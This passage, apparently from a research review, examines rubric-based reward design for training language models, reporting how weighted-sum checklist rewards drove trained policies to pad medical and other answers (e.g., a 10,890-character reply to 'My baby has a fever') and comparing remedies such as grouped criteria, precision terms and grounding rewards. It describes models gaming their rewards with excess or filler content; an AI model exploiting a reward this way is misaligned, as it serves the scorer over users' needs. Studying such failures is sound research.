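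Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness fell by a similar amount, from 62.5 to 29.5. An LLM judge applied both sets of criteria. It agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on the benchmark's measure), so judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

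In one test conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One requires a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other requires the policy either to get the information it needs to judge the urgency or to give advice for the likely situations.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters, so length may explain the low appropriateness score. Halving the maximum response length made the trained answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. Length could still be a cause, because the shorter answers averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the original length. But the result shows that a large cut in length is not enough to make answers appropriate when the reward still credits each point separately.

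Tripling the weights of critical criteria, along with smaller changes to other weights, did not help either (25.3). A strong penalty for drifting from the original model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the policy had learned little. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers selected with similar checklists raised appropriateness to 66.3. The checklists can therefore help select good answers, although the quality of the available examples may explain much of that gain.

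The harm also depends on the task. Training with the weighted sum lowered scores on a separate set of general appropriateness criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, two LLM judges that saw no checklist disagreed about whether the longer answers were better. Among pairs where each had a consistent preference, one chose the untrained model's answer 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%.

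### Rewarding groups of criteria

The proposed remedy, called ProRubric, divides the checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If group k has total weight Wₖ, and gₖ is 1 when the response meets all its criteria and 0 otherwise, the reward is:

R(x, y) = (W₁g₁ + … + W_Kg_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

For the ratings function, computing the right average and handling an empty list could form one group worth 15 points, and the three documentation items could form another worth 12. The program with the wrong average would then score 12/27, or 0.44, down from 0.63. Version (d) would still score 0.56 and move ahead of it. The bare code in (a) would drop from 0.37 to zero because it fails on an empty list.

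Grouping also changes which additions are worth making. Assuming the criteria are independent, adding the last item in a 15-point group raises the expected score by 3 points if the policy meets the rest of the group 20% of the time, and by 13.5 points if it meets the rest 90% of the time.

ProRubric also uses a language model to rewrite each group of criteria as a short description that ends with a condition for failing the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups covering emergency advice, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The table compares several ways of using the medical criteria.

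| Reward used to train the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
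| ProRubric plus a criterion about scope | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. These answers scored 34.9, compared with 27.1 for the length-limited ones, and were much longer, so brevity can't explain the difference. The strict rule isn't essential, though, because asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. None of these alternatives gives any criterion a fixed number of points by itself.

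ProRubric still left appropriateness 17.3 points below the untrained model. It adds up the scores from its groups, so success in one can compensate for failure in another, and extra material can still earn credit. Adding a scope criterion, which checks whether the answer addresses the request, stays within it and suits the user, helped further. But this criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria test, so some improvement on those criteria was to be expected.

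Discouraging breadth is also a drawback when the user wants a broad answer. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of questions about academic literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9. The ProRubric policy sometimes left out niche methods that the weighted-sum policy listed.

### Adding a precision term

Grouping changes the reward for additions but doesn't directly penalise unneeded text. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat rubric coverage as recall, the share of wanted content that an answer includes. They add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and combine the two:

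F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the two count equally. Larger values give recall more weight.

An LLM judge checks each sentence in an answer for errors and matches it to the criteria it helps satisfy. Each criterion is worth one unit of credit, split equally among its matching sentences. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer.

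Suppose a user asks how to treat mild sunburn, and the checklist has five equally weighted points. A short answer has four correct sentences, three of which cover one point each. A long answer has 16 correct sentences and covers four points. It has one sentence on each of the first two points, two on the third and four on the fourth, and the other eight sentences cover none of the points. Each sentence on the third point receives half a unit of credit, and each sentence on the fourth receives a quarter. With a threshold of 0.5, only four of the 16 sentences count as necessary.

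| Answer | Recall | Precision | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Long | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0.38 |

A coverage reward favours the long answer, while F₁ favours the short one. But all four sentences on the fourth point count as unnecessary, even though deleting them all would lose that point. The calculation is the same whether they repeat one another or explain the point carefully.

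Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and tested it on medical questions from RubricHub. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The judge didn't see the checklist.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
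| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| F₁ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The F₁ reward lowered recall by 3.2 points compared with the coverage reward but more than doubled precision. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 7.1% with coverage alone to 74.1% with the F₁ reward. A reward based on the judge's overall preference achieved nearly the same win rate, so the main advantage of the precision term is that it kept more of the coverage.

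The two general criteria were that answers be factually correct and contain nothing unnecessary, but they hardly improved the win rate on RubricHub. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one criterion about scope to the weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. That criterion's weight was at least a fifth of the original checklist's total weight. A general criterion against excess may have little effect if a response can make up for failing it by satisfying other criteria.

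Precision also depends on the quality of the checklist. In a test on 40 answers, Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences, starting with those the credit method had marked as unnecessary, and found almost no loss of coverage until 40% of the sentences were gone. The method can therefore find text that contributes little to the checklist, but users may value things the checklist omits. If the checklist for the ratings function left out the empty list, a sentence explaining that case would lower precision even though most shops need it. If the checklist included the command-line tool, a sentence describing the tool would count as necessary.

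### True claims that don't answer the question

Rewards for factual accuracy can favour extra content even without a checklist. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined a training method called FactGRPO. Its reward depends on T, the number of factual claims in a response, and S, the number that retrieved evidence supports:

r = S / (1 + T) + a × log(1 + S) + b × relevance

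The first term measures accuracy, the second, weighted by a, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by b, is a relevance score from an LLM judge. The released configuration sets a to zero, but adding true claims still raises the first term. A response with four supported claims out of five scores 4/6, or 0.67, on that term. Adding five true claims on an unrelated subject raises this to 9/11, or 0.82. Only the relevance term can discourage such additions, and in practice it had little influence on the total.

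Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler claims" for claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt. Among biographies from their trained model, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims. This compares different biographies, so those with more filler may also have contained more useful facts. The relevance labels are also uncertain. In a human audit, among the claims on which both annotators agreed, only 55% of those the automatic check had labelled irrelevant were irrelevant.

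The formula gives a policy an incentive to add filler, but this training run doesn't show that the policy learned to do so. About 36% of its biographies contained filler, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for the methods that produced long answers. It also made fewer claims per biography than the untrained model (25.4 versus 27.6). The run used only a tenth of the published amount of training, and the reward stayed flat, so longer training could give a different result.

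### When saying less earns more

A reward can also make answers too sparse. One reward in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave an answer one point if every sentence was supported by a supplied document or general knowledge, and zero otherwise. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence answer earns the point 60% of the time and a thirty-sentence answer only 21%. Leaving out doubtful sentences therefore raises the expected reward, even if the user needed them.

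For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with a reward for covering a checklist of required and optional points. Required points earned up to 0.8. Optional points could add another 0.2, but only if the answer covered every required point, so they couldn't make up for a missing one. A third reward gave 50% of its weight to grounding, 40% to coverage and 10% to whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

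| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combination | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Grounding here is the share of answers in which every sentence has support. Training for grounding alone nearly doubled it but reduced coverage by more than a quarter. Training for coverage alone more than doubled the number of claims and left fewer than one answer in ten fully supported. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the grounding-only reward cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163.

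The grounding measure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a long answer with one unsupported sentence fails just as a short answer full of them does. Still, the loss of coverage is a drawback of rewarding accuracy alone. The combined reward improved both grounding and coverage over the untrained model, but improved each less than the reward that targeted it alone.
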